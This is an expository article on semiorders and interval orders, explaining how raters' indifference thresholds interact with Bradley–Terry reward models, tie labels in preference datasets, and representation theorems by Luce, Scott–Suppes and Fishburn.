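# Semiorders, ties and reward models: what happens when human raters have thresholds

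## Preference labels, ties and the reward models fitted to them

A semiorder is a preference relation with a threshold, in which a person prefers one option to another only when it is better by more than a fixed amount, and is indifferent when the gap is smaller. The psychologist Luce introduced the concept in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) for people who cannot tell very similar things apart. It now applies to training language models. Developers ask people to compare pairs of responses, then fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a single number, to the recorded judgements. The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which has no threshold.

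### Cups of coffee

Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010) reproduces Luce's coffee example. A drinker prefers a cup with one cube of sugar to a cup with five. There are 401 cups, ranging from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker cannot taste a hundredth of a cube, so is indifferent between the cups in each of the 400 neighbouring pairs, but still prefers the first cup to the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) has a version with 1,000 cups and single grains of sugar, and classes it with the sorites paradox, in which many steps too small to notice add up to a large change.

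The notation x ≻ y means that the drinker strictly prefers x to y, and x ~ y means that the drinker is indifferent, strictly preferring neither. Weak preference, x ≽ y, means that either x ≻ y or x ~ y holds, so x is at least as good as y to the drinker. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. It is complete if it holds in at least one direction between any two options. A weak order is a relation ≽ that is both transitive and complete, which amounts to a ranking that allows ties.

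Weak orders matter because they are the preferences that ordinary utility numbers can describe. Suzuki credits Cantor with the theorem that, on a countable set of options, ≽ is a weak order exactly when some function u gives each option a number such that x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y). The numbers represent only the ranking, so doubling or cubing all of them leaves it unchanged.

The coffee drinker does not fit this model, because the model makes indifference transitive. Suppose x ~ y and y ~ z. Indifference is weak preference in both directions, so x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and transitivity gives x ≽ z. Likewise, z ≽ y and y ≽ x give z ≽ x, so x ~ z. Utilities lead to the same result, since u(x) = u(y) and u(y) = u(z) imply u(x) = u(z). If this holds along the whole row of cups, the drinker must be indifferent between one cube and five, which is false.

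A threshold removes the contradiction. Let δ be the smallest difference in utility that the drinker can notice or cares about, which psychologists call the just noticeable difference, and let x ≻ y hold exactly when u(x) − u(y) > δ. Suppose δ is worth half a cube of sugar. The drinker is then indifferent between cups 1 and 41, which differ by 0.4 of a cube, and between cups 41 and 81, which also differ by 0.4. But cups 1 and 81 differ by 0.8 of a cube, so the drinker prefers cup 1.

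### How developers make a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human comparisons to train language models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score well under the reward model.

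A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a rater prefers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to claim to be busy and let the professor deal with it. The rater prefers the polite draft. The reward model fitted to these labels is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's final internal state into one number, r(x), for each response x.

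The Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to the labels. In its basic form every item has a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers x to y is x's share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as e to the power r turns this into a function of the reward difference alone:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If x has a reward of 3 and y has a reward of 2, the model predicts that x wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Rewards of 103 and 102 give the same prediction because their difference is also 1. A difference of 0.1 gives about 0.52, and a difference of zero gives exactly one half. The model allows only two outcomes, a win for x or a win for y, and their probabilities sum to 1, so it assigns no probability to a tie.

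Fitting the reward model means choosing the network's weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training lowers its average over the dataset. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response's reward is 1 higher than the rejected response's and 1.31 when it is 1 lower, so the weights move further in the second case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

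Once fitted, the reward model can score new responses without a rater. Lambert describes two main uses. Developers can generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. They normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the score is only a proxy for what people want. In both uses, the way the fitting treats near-equal pairs affects the language model's responses.

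### What the rater may answer

Label formats differ most in whether the rater may decline to choose. Under forced choice, the rater must pick one of the two responses. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, the largest recent public release of human preference data that Lambert knows of, combine forced choice with a scale. The rater marks one response as slightly better, better or much better, and cannot mark them as equally good. Raters can avoid choosing only by rejecting both responses as invalid. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) left out a tie option to discourage neutral ratings and make raters look more closely at small differences.

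Their data give the policy some support. Raters also scored each response separately on a five-point scale, and in 45.5% of the cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score, the comparison still showed a consistent preference for one of them, so a tie on a coarse scale can hide a real difference. But slight preferences may be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use stored information about them, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models. The sample is tiny, but forced choice cannot explain the instability, because participants could have answered "about the same".

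Other projects let raters call a tie. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) explicitly allowed ties in its instructions and offered four labels: A, B, tie, and one for pairs where both responses are bad or the annotator cannot judge. Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, also has a tie button. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes and found a median tie rate of 11.4%. Among pairs whose decisive votes split almost evenly, the median was 21.1%. Thresholds would produce that pattern, but the figures pool many voters and prompts, so they are weak evidence for any individual's threshold.

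Graded scales don't always allow ties. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale of Anthropic's early work, which rules out ties because it has an even number of points. Grades are also an imperfect measure of preference strength. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the successor dataset with more than 40,000 samples, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that preferences in the three subsets annotated through one vendor clustered around "better" on either side of the scale, while those in the multilingual subset, annotated through another vendor, clustered near the middle. They suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

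### What becomes of near-equal pairs

A HelpSteer3-Preference rater who can barely tell two responses apart must still mark one as slightly better. The plain Bradley–Terry loss treats that choice as an ordinary win, using the same form as for a lopsided pair. Nvidia's team reduces the effect of these forced choices by using several raters. For each pair, it averages the three scores that agree most and rounds to the nearest whole number. Scores of −1, −1 and +1 become zero, and the team excludes pairs that score zero from reward model training. In the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference data, 22% of samples had an overall score of zero. Those zeros came from disagreement between raters, because no rater could mark two responses as equal.

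The loss can also accept a label of one half. Let ℓ be 1 when x wins and 0 when y wins, and let d be the reward difference r(x) − r(y). The general form of the loss is

−ℓ log σ(d) − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − σ(d))

and nothing in it requires ℓ to be a whole number. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes soft labels of this kind, which developers obtain by pooling several raters. A tie becomes ℓ = ½, and the loss for that pair is smallest when the two rewards are equal. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set the label to the fraction of annotators who prefer the first response. Each annotator votes for one side or the other, so a label of one half there means an even split and not a tie that anyone called. Where raters can call ties, a tie can count as half a vote for each side, one of the conventions that *How Many Human Judgments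 Are Enough?* compares. Under that convention two votes for x, one for y and one tie would give a label of 0.625.

*RENEW* (2026) directly compares labelling ties 0.5 with excluding them, though in a neighbouring field. It trains world models, networks that predict how an environment will change, on comparisons from an automatic oracle instead of a person. It excludes ties by default, and labelling them 0.5 instead made a small and inconsistent difference. A tie from the oracle means exactly equal error, a much stricter condition than a human rater having no clear preference.

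Discarding ties is common with human labels as well. *ResponseRank* (2025) ignored ties in both training and evaluation on MultiPref, a dataset with four human annotations for each pair, although ties made up 26.32% of the annotations. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes an earlier example from the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who kept pairs where one response was "significantly better or better" and threw out pairs of similar responses. Meta did this for direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, using the same Bradley–Terry probability. Chen and colleagues object that the practice wastes expensive judgements.

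Developers who have graded labels can put the grade into the loss. Wang and colleagues tried two versions on HelpSteer2-Preference, with a strength m of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin version, −log σ(d − m), subtracts the strength from the reward difference, so a "much better" response needs a larger lead before its loss becomes small. The scaled version, −m log σ(d), multiplies the loss by the strength, so one "much better" pair weighs as much as three "slightly better" ones. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models rank the better response higher, the scaled version reached 92.7 when trained from scratch, against 91.5 for both the margin version and the plain loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a model with steeper weights, which are 1 when both responses are at the same quality level (both good,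 say), 3 for adjacent levels and 10 for good against bad. This scheme still counts a near-equal pair as a win for one side, but gives it a tenth of the weight of a good-against-bad pair.

### Three assumptions to keep apart

Criticism of Bradley–Terry reward models tends to conflate several complaints. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "no ties" and transitivity among the model's limitations and adds that "Humans aren't transitive", but does not distinguish intransitive preference from intransitive indifference. These complaints involve three assumptions, and a threshold affects each differently.

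Strict preference is still transitive. If u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than δ, and u(y) exceeds u(z) by more than δ, then u(x) exceeds u(z) by more than 2δ. A rater with a single threshold on a single scale therefore never prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

Indifference is not always transitive, as in the coffee example. The assumption that it is transitive is easy to miss because standard presentations can rule out indifference from the start. Zeng and colleagues start from a preference relation that is transitive and complete in the strong sense that the decision maker strictly prefers one of any two options. They then represent it by a reward, with a ≻ b exactly when r(a) > r(b). The coffee drinker's strict preferences are transitive, but no reward function can represent them this way. Neighbouring cups would need equal rewards, so every cup in the row would have the same reward, even though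 the drinker strictly prefers some cups to others.

The remaining assumption, that choice probability is a logistic function of the reward difference, concerns how often a rater picks x when a comparison is repeated. It does not follow from either kind of transitivity. Zeng and colleagues derive it by supposing that the rater perceives each reward with a random error and picks the response whose reward looks larger. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the result is the logistic function. Normal errors of equal spread would change the probabilities but not the ranking of the responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that the logistic form is used because it gives a simple loss, and does not claim that human values have that shape.

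Whether a threshold breaks the logistic assumption therefore depends on how the rater chooses near it. A rater who tosses a coin when the gap is δ or less, and always picks the better response when it is larger, picks the better response at a rate of one half in the first case and one in the second. No logistic curve fits those rates, since σ(d) equals one half only at d = 0 and never reaches one. A rater whose threshold shifts from one comparison to the next would have smoother rates, and a logistic curve might come close to them.

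## Semiorders and interval orders: definitions, forbidden patterns and representations

A developer sees a rater's judgements but not the utilities behind them. Suppose five responses to one prompt, P, Q, R, S and T, have latent utilities 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.7 and 2.9, and the rater's threshold is 1. The rater judges all ten pairs without error and may call a tie, so a tie label here always means indifference. Seven pairs have a winner: R beats P, S beats P and Q, and T beats the other four. The rater calls the other three pairs ties: P and Q (a gap of 0.6), Q and R (0.6), and R and S (0.5).

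From those ten labels alone, the developer can check whether a constant threshold could have produced them and can recover the order of all five responses, including adjacent responses that tie.

### Two axioms

The definitions use only the strict relation ≻. They start from irreflexivity, which means that no item beats itself. An interval order is an irreflexive relation that also meets this condition for all items a, b, c and d:

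Interval axiom: if a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b.

So whenever two comparisons each have a winner, at least one of the winners also beats the other comparison's loser. A semiorder is an interval order that meets a further condition for all items a, b, c and w:

Semiorder axiom: if a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ w or w ≻ c.

Here w can be any item, and it must either lose to the top of the chain or beat the bottom. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, put the axioms in this form, which simplifies Luce's original list. Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006), in *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds*, call the interval axiom the Ferrers property and the semiorder axiom semitransitivity.

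A constant threshold δ guarantees both axioms. Suppose a ≻ b and c ≻ d, so that u(a) > u(b) + δ and u(c) > u(d) + δ. If u(a) ≥ u(c), then u(a) > u(d) + δ, so a ≻ d. If u(c) > u(a), then u(c) > u(b) + δ, so c ≻ b. For the semiorder axiom, suppose that a ≻ b ≻ c but that neither a ≻ w nor w ≻ c holds. Then u(w) is at least u(a) − δ and at most u(c) + δ, so u(a) ≤ u(c) + 2δ. But a ≻ b and b ≻ c together imply u(a) > u(c) + 2δ, a contradiction.

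Neither definition includes the transitivity of strict preference, because it follows from either axiom. Suppose a ≻ b and b ≻ c. The interval axiom then gives a ≻ c or b ≻ b, and the semiorder axiom, with w = c, gives a ≻ c or c ≻ c. Irreflexivity rules out b ≻ b and c ≻ c, so a ≻ c in both cases. A rater who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x therefore violates both axioms.

In a weak order, if a ≻ b, then every item w loses to a or beats b. The five responses break this condition, since R beats P while Q ties with both. The semiorder axiom is weaker, requiring only that if a ≻ b ≻ c, then every item w loses to a or beats c.

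### The patterns 2+2 and 3+1

Mathematicians often state the axioms as forbidden patterns. A chain is a row of items in which each beats all those after it. The pattern 2+2 consists of two separate chains, a ≻ b and c ≻ d, where each item in one chain ties with both items in the other. The pattern 3+1 consists of a chain a ≻ b ≻ c and a fourth item w that ties with all three. Among irreflexive, transitive relations, the interval orders are those that contain no 2+2, and the semiorders are those that contain neither pattern.

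These patterns include ties that are not stated in the axioms but follow from transitivity. A violation of the interval axiom requires only that a ≻ b and c ≻ d, while a does not beat d and c does not beat b. If d beat a, then c would beat b through the chain c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b. If a beat c, then a would beat d. Similar arguments cover the other crossing pairs, so all four are ties. In the same way, an item w that breaks the semiorder axiom ties with a, b and c. It cannot beat a or b, since it would then beat c, and it cannot lose to b or c, since it would then lose to a.

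Drafts of the student's email to the professor can illustrate both patterns. Suppose a rater prefers one polite draft to another and one blunt draft to another, but calls every polite draft about equal to every blunt one. This is a 2+2, and no single scale with a threshold can produce it, because the higher-scoring of the two preferred drafts would also have to beat the worse draft in the other pair. A 3+1 would arise if the rater easily ranked three short drafts but could not say whether a long, uneven one was better or worse than any of them.

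Each pattern involves only four items, so a developer can check a large set of labels four items at a time. Scott and Suppes point out this advantage and prove that it doesn't hold for a closely related kind of data, in which people judge whether x's lead over y is larger than z's lead over w. For any number n, there are inconsistent datasets of this kind in which every selection of n items looks consistent.

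### From nested sets to intervals

Fishburn (1970), in *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals*, proved that the items in any finite interval order can be assigned intervals on a line so that x ≻ y exactly when x's interval lies wholly above y's. According to Isaak's *Interval order representation via shortest paths*, Norbert Wiener had anticipated the result in 1914.

For a finite set, we can construct the intervals as follows. Let below(x) be the set of items that x beats. If neither below(a) nor below(c) contains the other, then a beats some item b that c does not beat, and c beats some item d that a does not beat, which makes a 2+2. An interval order has no 2+2, so for any two of these sets, one contains the other. We can therefore list the distinct sets in increasing order as B₁ ⊂ B₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Bₘ.

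The lower end of x's interval, lo(x), is the position of below(x) in that row. The upper end, hi(x), is the position of the last set that does not contain x. The sets only grow, so y belongs to the set at position i exactly when i > hi(y). Therefore x beats y exactly when lo(x) > hi(y). No item beats itself, so x is not in below(x), which means lo(x) ≤ hi(x).

For the five responses, below(P) and below(Q) are both empty, below(R) is {P}, below(S) is {P, Q} and below(T) is {P, Q, R, S}, which gives four distinct sets. The intervals for P, S and T are the single points 1, 3 and 4, respectively. Q's interval runs from 1 to 2, and R's runs from 2 to 3. P and Q share the point 1, Q and R share 2, and R and S share 3. No other intervals overlap, so the three overlaps match the three ties.

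*Finding a Representation of an Interval Order*, a section of the textbook *Applied Combinatorics*, turns this argument into an algorithm that takes any partial order and returns either a set of intervals or a 2+2. In its ten-item example, deleting one comparison creates a 2+2. An item that ties with every other item gets the interval from 1 to m, the full width of the line.

### When one threshold is enough

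The intervals just found have different lengths, but a constant threshold gives intervals of equal length. If x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ, then the interval from u(x) to u(x) + δ can represent x. The original utilities give P the interval from 0 to 1, Q from 0.6 to 1.6, R from 1.2 to 2.2, S from 1.7 to 2.7 and T from 2.9 to 3.9. Among the first four, each interval overlaps only its immediate neighbours, and a gap between 2.7 and 2.9 separates S from T. Dividing all utilities by δ turns any constant threshold into 1, so mathematicians speak of unit intervals.

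Equal lengths rule out 3+1. In a chain a ≻ b ≻ c the three intervals are separate, with b's in the middle. An interval that meets both a's and c's must extend past b's at both ends, so it is longer than b's.

Scott and Suppes proved that every finite semiorder has a utility u such that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + 1. The condition could equally be u(x) ≥ u(y) + 1, because, as Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021) explain in *Unit representation of semiorders I*, one can always choose u on a finite set so that no two utilities differ by exactly 1.

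Isaak gives a short proof that treats the labels as inequalities. Let γ be a small positive number. A win x ≻ y requires u(x) ≥ u(y) + 1 + γ. A tie x ~ y requires u(x) ≥ u(y) − 1 and u(y) ≥ u(x) − 1. Inequalities of this kind have a solution unless some of them form a loop, leading from an item back to itself, that adds up to a contradiction. A 2+2 contains such a loop:

u(a) ≥ u(b) + 1 + γ
u(b) ≥ u(c) − 1
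u(c) ≥ u(d) + 1 + γ
u(d) ≥ u(a) − 1

Adding the four lines cancels every utility and leaves 0 ≥ 2γ, which is false. In a 3+1, the loop through a, b, c and w has two wins followed by two ties, and its inequalities also add up to 0 ≥ 2γ.

We still have to show that every contradictory loop leads to one of these patterns. Take a contradictory loop with as few steps as possible. If γ is small enough (less than 1/n is enough for n items), the loop has at least as many wins as ties. It cannot consist only of wins, because strict preference is transitive. So it contains either a win, a tie and a win in succession, or two wins followed by a tie.

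Suppose a shortest contradictory loop contains a ≻ b, b ~ c and c ≻ d. If a beat d, that win could replace the three steps and make the loop shorter. If d beat a, then c would beat b by transitivity, but b and c tie. So a and d tie, and the four items form a 2+2. If the loop contains a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ~ w instead, the same reasoning shows that a and w tie, which gives a 3+1. A finite semiorder contains neither pattern, so its inequalities have a solution.

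The proof also gives a way to compute the utilities. The inequalities form a network of arrows with lengths, and standard shortest-path algorithms find either a solution or a loop of inequalities that can't all hold. Some algorithms for semiorders take time that grows with the square of the number of items, about as long as reading a label for every pair.

A reward model can therefore keep its basic design of one number per response and still describe a rater with intransitive indifference exactly, as long as it compares the differences between those numbers with a threshold.

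### Thresholds that vary

Luce's original theorem did not require a constant threshold. Luce let the just noticeable difference depend on the level of utility, which sounds more general. Suppose, for instance, that a rater scores responses on a positive scale v and notices an improvement only when it exceeds 10% of the lower score. The threshold is then 1 for a response that scores 10, and 10 for a response that scores 100. But x ≻ y exactly when v(x) > 1.1 × v(y), and taking logarithms gives

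log v(x) > log v(y) + log 1.1

This is a constant threshold on a different utility scale. The preferences have not changed, so they form a semiorder under either description.

The same is true of any threshold function δ(u) for which u + δ(u), the upper end of the interval, never falls as u rises. *Limits of interval orders and semiorders* (2011) notes that intervals of this form always produce a semiorder. None of them can extend past another at both ends, and in a 3+1, w's interval would have to extend past both ends of b's. Bogart and West (1997), in *A Short Proof that "Proper = Unit"*, show how to make the lengths equal. They first adjust the intervals so that none contains another. Then they work from left to right, stretching or shrinking each interval to length 1 and shifting everything beyond it, without changing the order of the endpoints. That order determines which intervals overlap,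 so every win and tie stays the same.

Choosing each item's interval length separately does allow new relations. Let c's interval run from 0 to 1, b's from 2 to 3, a's from 4 to 5 and w's from 0.5 to 4.5. Then a ≻ b ≻ c, and w ties with all three. This is a 3+1, which no constant threshold can represent. The threshold now depends on the particular item and not only on how good it is, as might happen if some responses were harder to judge than others.

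The longer the chain that a single item ties with, the more unequal the thresholds have to be. Fishburn proved that, for a whole number k, an interval order has a representation with all lengths between 1 and k exactly when no item ties with every member of a chain of k + 2 items. For k = 1, this condition is the ban on 3+1. *A Simple Proof Characterizing Interval Orders with Interval Lengths* (Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk, 2017) gives a simpler proof. If a response ties with every member of a chain of ten, its interval must cover the middle eight intervals of the chain, so it is more than eight times as long as the shortest of those eight.

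Aleskerov and colleagues also consider a threshold that can differ for every pair of items. Such a threshold can represent any relation without cycles, including one in which strict preference is not transitive because a ≻ b and b ≻ c but a ties with c. The table lists the classes from most to least restrictive, for finite sets and nonnegative thresholds.

| Class | Condition on ≻ | x ≻ y exactly when |
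|---|---|---|
| Weak order | If a ≻ b, every w loses to a or beats b; no item beats itself | u(x) > u(y) |
| Semiorder | No 2+2 and no 3+1; transitive and irreflexive | u(x) > u(y) + δ |
| Interval order | No 2+2; transitive and irreflexive | u(x) > u(y) + δ(y) |
| Acyclic relation | No cycles | u(x) > u(y) + δ(x, y), with δ(x, y) = δ(y, x) |

### The hidden ranking

When indifference is not transitive, ties give information about order. Suppose a ~ b, b ~ c and a ≻ c. Since a beats c, u(a) is greater than u(c) + δ. Since a and b tie, u(b) is at least u(a) − δ, which is greater than u(c). Since b and c tie, u(b) is at most u(c) + δ, which is less than u(a). The three judgements together therefore imply that u(a) > u(b) > u(c), even though the rater cannot tell b from either a or c.

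The ranking that emerges from such comparisons can be defined using only wins. We say that x ranks at least as high as y, written x ≽* y, when x beats everything that y beats and everything that beats x also beats y. Scott and Suppes use this relation in their proof, and Bouyssou and Pirlot call it the trace of the semiorder. It is a weak order compatible with the semiorder, because x ranks strictly above y whenever x ≻ y.

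Transitivity follows directly from the definition, but completeness depends on both axioms. The interval axiom makes the sets of items below each item nested, and likewise the sets above. An interval order therefore ranks items in two ways, by their lower ends and by their upper ends. For the two rankings to disagree about b and w, b would have to beat some item c that w does not beat, while some item a beats b but not w. Then a ≻ b ≻ c, with w neither losing to a nor beating c, which the semiorder axiom forbids. Without that axiom, the rankings can disagree. For example, a wide interval starts lower and ends higher than a narrow one inside it, and the preferences do not determine which item is better.

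The labels alone now determine the order of the five responses. T beats everything. R and S lose only to T, but S beats P and Q while R beats only P, so S ranks above R. Q beats nothing and loses to S and T, so it ranks below R. P also beats nothing, but it loses to R, S and T, so it comes last. The result is T, S, R, Q, P, the same order as the utilities. Subtracting each response's losses from its wins gives this order more quickly, with scores of 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3. This works for any finite semiorder in which the rater has judged every pair, because an item that ranks above another has at least as many wins and no more losses, and differs from it in at least one of the two.

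In the coffee example with a threshold of half a cube, the hidden ranking separates all 401 cups. The drinker cannot taste the difference between cups 100 and 101. But cup 100 has 0.51 of a cube less sugar than cup 151, so the drinker prefers it, whereas cup 101 has exactly half a cube less, so the drinker is indifferent. Comparing both cups with cup 151 therefore shows their order. With a threshold of 2.5 cubes, the 101 cups from 151 to 251 would tie with every cup in the row, so the drinker's preferences would not rank any of them above another.

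If the hidden ranking puts one item strictly above another, every utility that represents the semiorder must give the first item a higher value. Two items that share a place in the ranking beat the same items and lose to the same items. Swapping their utilities leaves every preference unchanged, so the labels cannot determine which utility is higher.

### What the labels leave open about utility

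According to Luce and Suppes in *Representational Measurement Theory*, the two fundamental problems of measurement are whether a numerical representation exists and how far the data determine the numbers. Temperature measurements, for instance, leave the zero point and the unit open. So do the utilities of a semiorder, since one can add a constant to every utility, or multiply the utilities and the threshold by the same positive number. But even with the threshold fixed at 1 and the lowest utility at 0, much about the other utilities remains undetermined.

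The construction in Scott and Suppes shows how much. It works upwards through the hidden ranking, after merging any items that share a place. Number the items from 0 at the bottom. Item 0 gets utility 0, and an item i that ties with item 0 gets i/(i + 1). For any other item i, let j be the lowest item with which it ties, so that item i beats item j − 1. If j is a different item from i, the utility is

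u(i) = 1 + (i × u(j) + u(j − 1)) / (i + 1)

This is 1 plus a weighted average of the two utilities, so item i is more than 1 above the item it beats and less than 1 above the item it ties with. If item i beats everything below it, it ties only with itself, so j = i and solving the equation gives u(i) = u(i − 1) + i + 1.

The next table compares the result for the five responses, rounded to two decimals, with the original utilities and with another solution. All three give the same ten labels at a threshold of 1.

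| Utilities | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Scott and Suppes's construction | 0 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.13 | 7.13 |
| Another solution | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Q is halfway between P and R in the original utilities, nearer to P in the construction and much nearer to R in the other solution. The labels determine the order of the three responses, but not which of the two gaps is larger. T's lead over S is 1.2, 5 or 1.1, and it could be arbitrarily large because no chain of ties links T to the other responses. Bouyssou and Pirlot use this in their representation. They find utilities for each group of items linked by ties, then place the groups far enough apart.

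Within such a group, a chain of wins sets a lower limit on the utility difference between two items, and a chain of ties sets an upper limit. A chain of seven wins, each spanning at least 51 cups, links the first of the 401 cups to the last, so the first is more than seven thresholds better. A chain of eight ties, each spanning 50 cups, also links them, so the first is at most eight thresholds better. A long row of closely spaced items therefore determines utility much more tightly than five scattered responses do. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) describes the utilities determined by just noticeable differences as "almost unique". It follows the economist Edgeworth in using each person's threshold as a unit for comparing utility between people.

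### Infinite sets

Preference datasets are finite, so the theorems above cover them. On infinite sets, the two axioms no longer guarantee a constant threshold. Aleskerov and colleagues reproduce Fishburn's example of the whole numbers plus one extra item, ω. One number beats another when it is larger by more than 1, and ω beats every number. This is a semiorder, but u must rise by more than the threshold at each step of the chain 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, so u(ω) would have to exceed every finite value. A semiorder on a countable set, whose items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, has a constant-threshold representation if no infinite chain of wins has an item above or below all its members.

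On an uncountable set, even a ranking without a threshold may have no utility function. One example ranks all pairs (a, n), where a is a real number and n is 0 or 1, by a first and by n only if the values of a are equal. This ranking has no ties, but a utility function u would need a gap between u(a, 0) and u(a, 1) for each a, and none of these gaps could overlap. Each gap would contain a fraction, and there are only countably many fractions but uncountably many values of a. *Debreu's open gap lemma for semiorders* (2020) states the exact condition for a constant threshold on any set. The condition combines s-separability, a countability requirement of this kind, with regularity, which concerns infinite sequences. On uncountable sets, the choice between "more than δ" and "at least δ" also begins to matter. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021) show in *Unit representation of semiorders II* that some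 semiorders on these sets have a representation of one kind but not of the other.

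## From fixed thresholds to choice probabilities

Suppose the rater from the last section, whose threshold is 1, has to choose between Q and R. Their utilities differ by 0.6, so the rater is indifferent, and a semiorder doesn't predict the choice. The Bradley–Terry model does give a prediction here, but its probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1, so even a much worse response should sometimes win. Luce proposed semiorders in 1956 and, three years later, a general choice model that reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two options. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, treats both as accounts of people's imperfect ability to tell utilities apart, which has a limit in a semiorder and is prone to error in Luce's later model.

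### Cutting a Bradley–Terry model at a probability level

A Bradley–Terry model already contains semiorders. Choose a probability level c of at least one half, and write x ≻ y when x wins more than that share of repeated comparisons with y. At a level of 75%, σ(r(x) − r(y)) has to exceed 0.75, which happens exactly when

r(x) − r(y) > ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

This is a constant threshold on the reward, so the relation is a semiorder and the rewards represent it. Any other level c also gives a semiorder, with threshold ln(c/(1 − c)). The threshold is 0 at 50%, which makes the relation a weak order, and rises to 0.41 at 60%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%.

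Suppose the utilities of P, Q, R, S and T (0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.7 and 2.9) are Bradley–Terry rewards. A cut at 60% then ranks all five responses without ties, because the better response in every pair is chosen more than 60% of the time. A cut at 75% gives the same seven wins and three ties as the labels of the rater with a threshold of 1. At 90%, only T's wins over P and Q remain. No rater in this model has a threshold, and the ties come entirely from the level the analyst chose. A semiorder obtained by cutting choice frequencies is therefore not evidence that any rater has a threshold.

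This depends little on the logistic curve. Suppose only that each option has a utility, and that replacing an option with one of higher utility never lowers the chance of winning. *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I* (Ryan, 2016) calls this condition monotone scalability. Suppose a beats b and b beats c, both more often than the chosen level, and let w be any fourth option. If w's utility is no higher than b's, then a beats w at least as often as it beats b. If w's utility is higher than b's, then w beats c at least as often as b does. The semiorder axiom holds in both cases. The interval axiom also holds, because the better of two winners beats both losers more often than the chosen level.

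Horan traces the idea of cutting probabilities to Luce's 1959 monograph and to Roberts, who developed it into a theory of families of semiorders, with one semiorder for each level. The members of such a family can be the preferences of several people or of one person at different times, according to *Homogeneous Families of Semiorders and the Theory of Probabilistic Consistency* (Roberts, 1969), a research memorandum that preceded a 1971 journal article. Roberts compared various conditions for a family to be consistent enough to count as homogeneous and found almost all of them equivalent.

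### Elimination followed by chance

Horan's threshold Luce rule puts a threshold and random choice into one model. In Luce's 1959 model, the utility v(x) is the Bradley–Terry strength e^r(x), and the probability of choosing x from a set of any size is v(x) divided by the total utility of the set. Horan adds a stage before this one:

1. Each option has an interval of utilities around v(x). The person eliminates any option whose interval lies wholly below the interval of another available option.
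2. The person chooses among the remaining options with probability proportional to v.

The intervals must rank the options in the same order as v, and no interval may contain another, so elimination follows a semiorder. If the intervals are so wide that no option is eliminated, the rule reduces to Luce's model.

*General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) studies a constant threshold, in which x eliminates y when v(x) > (1 + α)v(y). In terms of rewards, x's reward must exceed y's by more than ln(1 + α). In their example, Alice usually picks wine over beer, sometimes picks soda over beer, and never picks soda over wine. Luce's model cannot describe Alice, because it would have to give soda a utility of zero, and then she would never pick soda over beer either.

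Now let wine, beer and soda have utilities of 4, 2 and 1, and let 1 + α be 3. Alice picks wine over beer 2/3 of the time and beer over soda 2/3 of the time. Alice always picks wine over soda, whereas under Luce's model the probability would be 4/5. When all three drinks are available, Alice rules out soda and picks wine with probability 2/3 and beer with probability 1/3. As the reward difference grows, Alice's probability of picking the better drink follows the logistic curve up to a difference of ln 3, where it reaches 0.75, and then jumps to 1.

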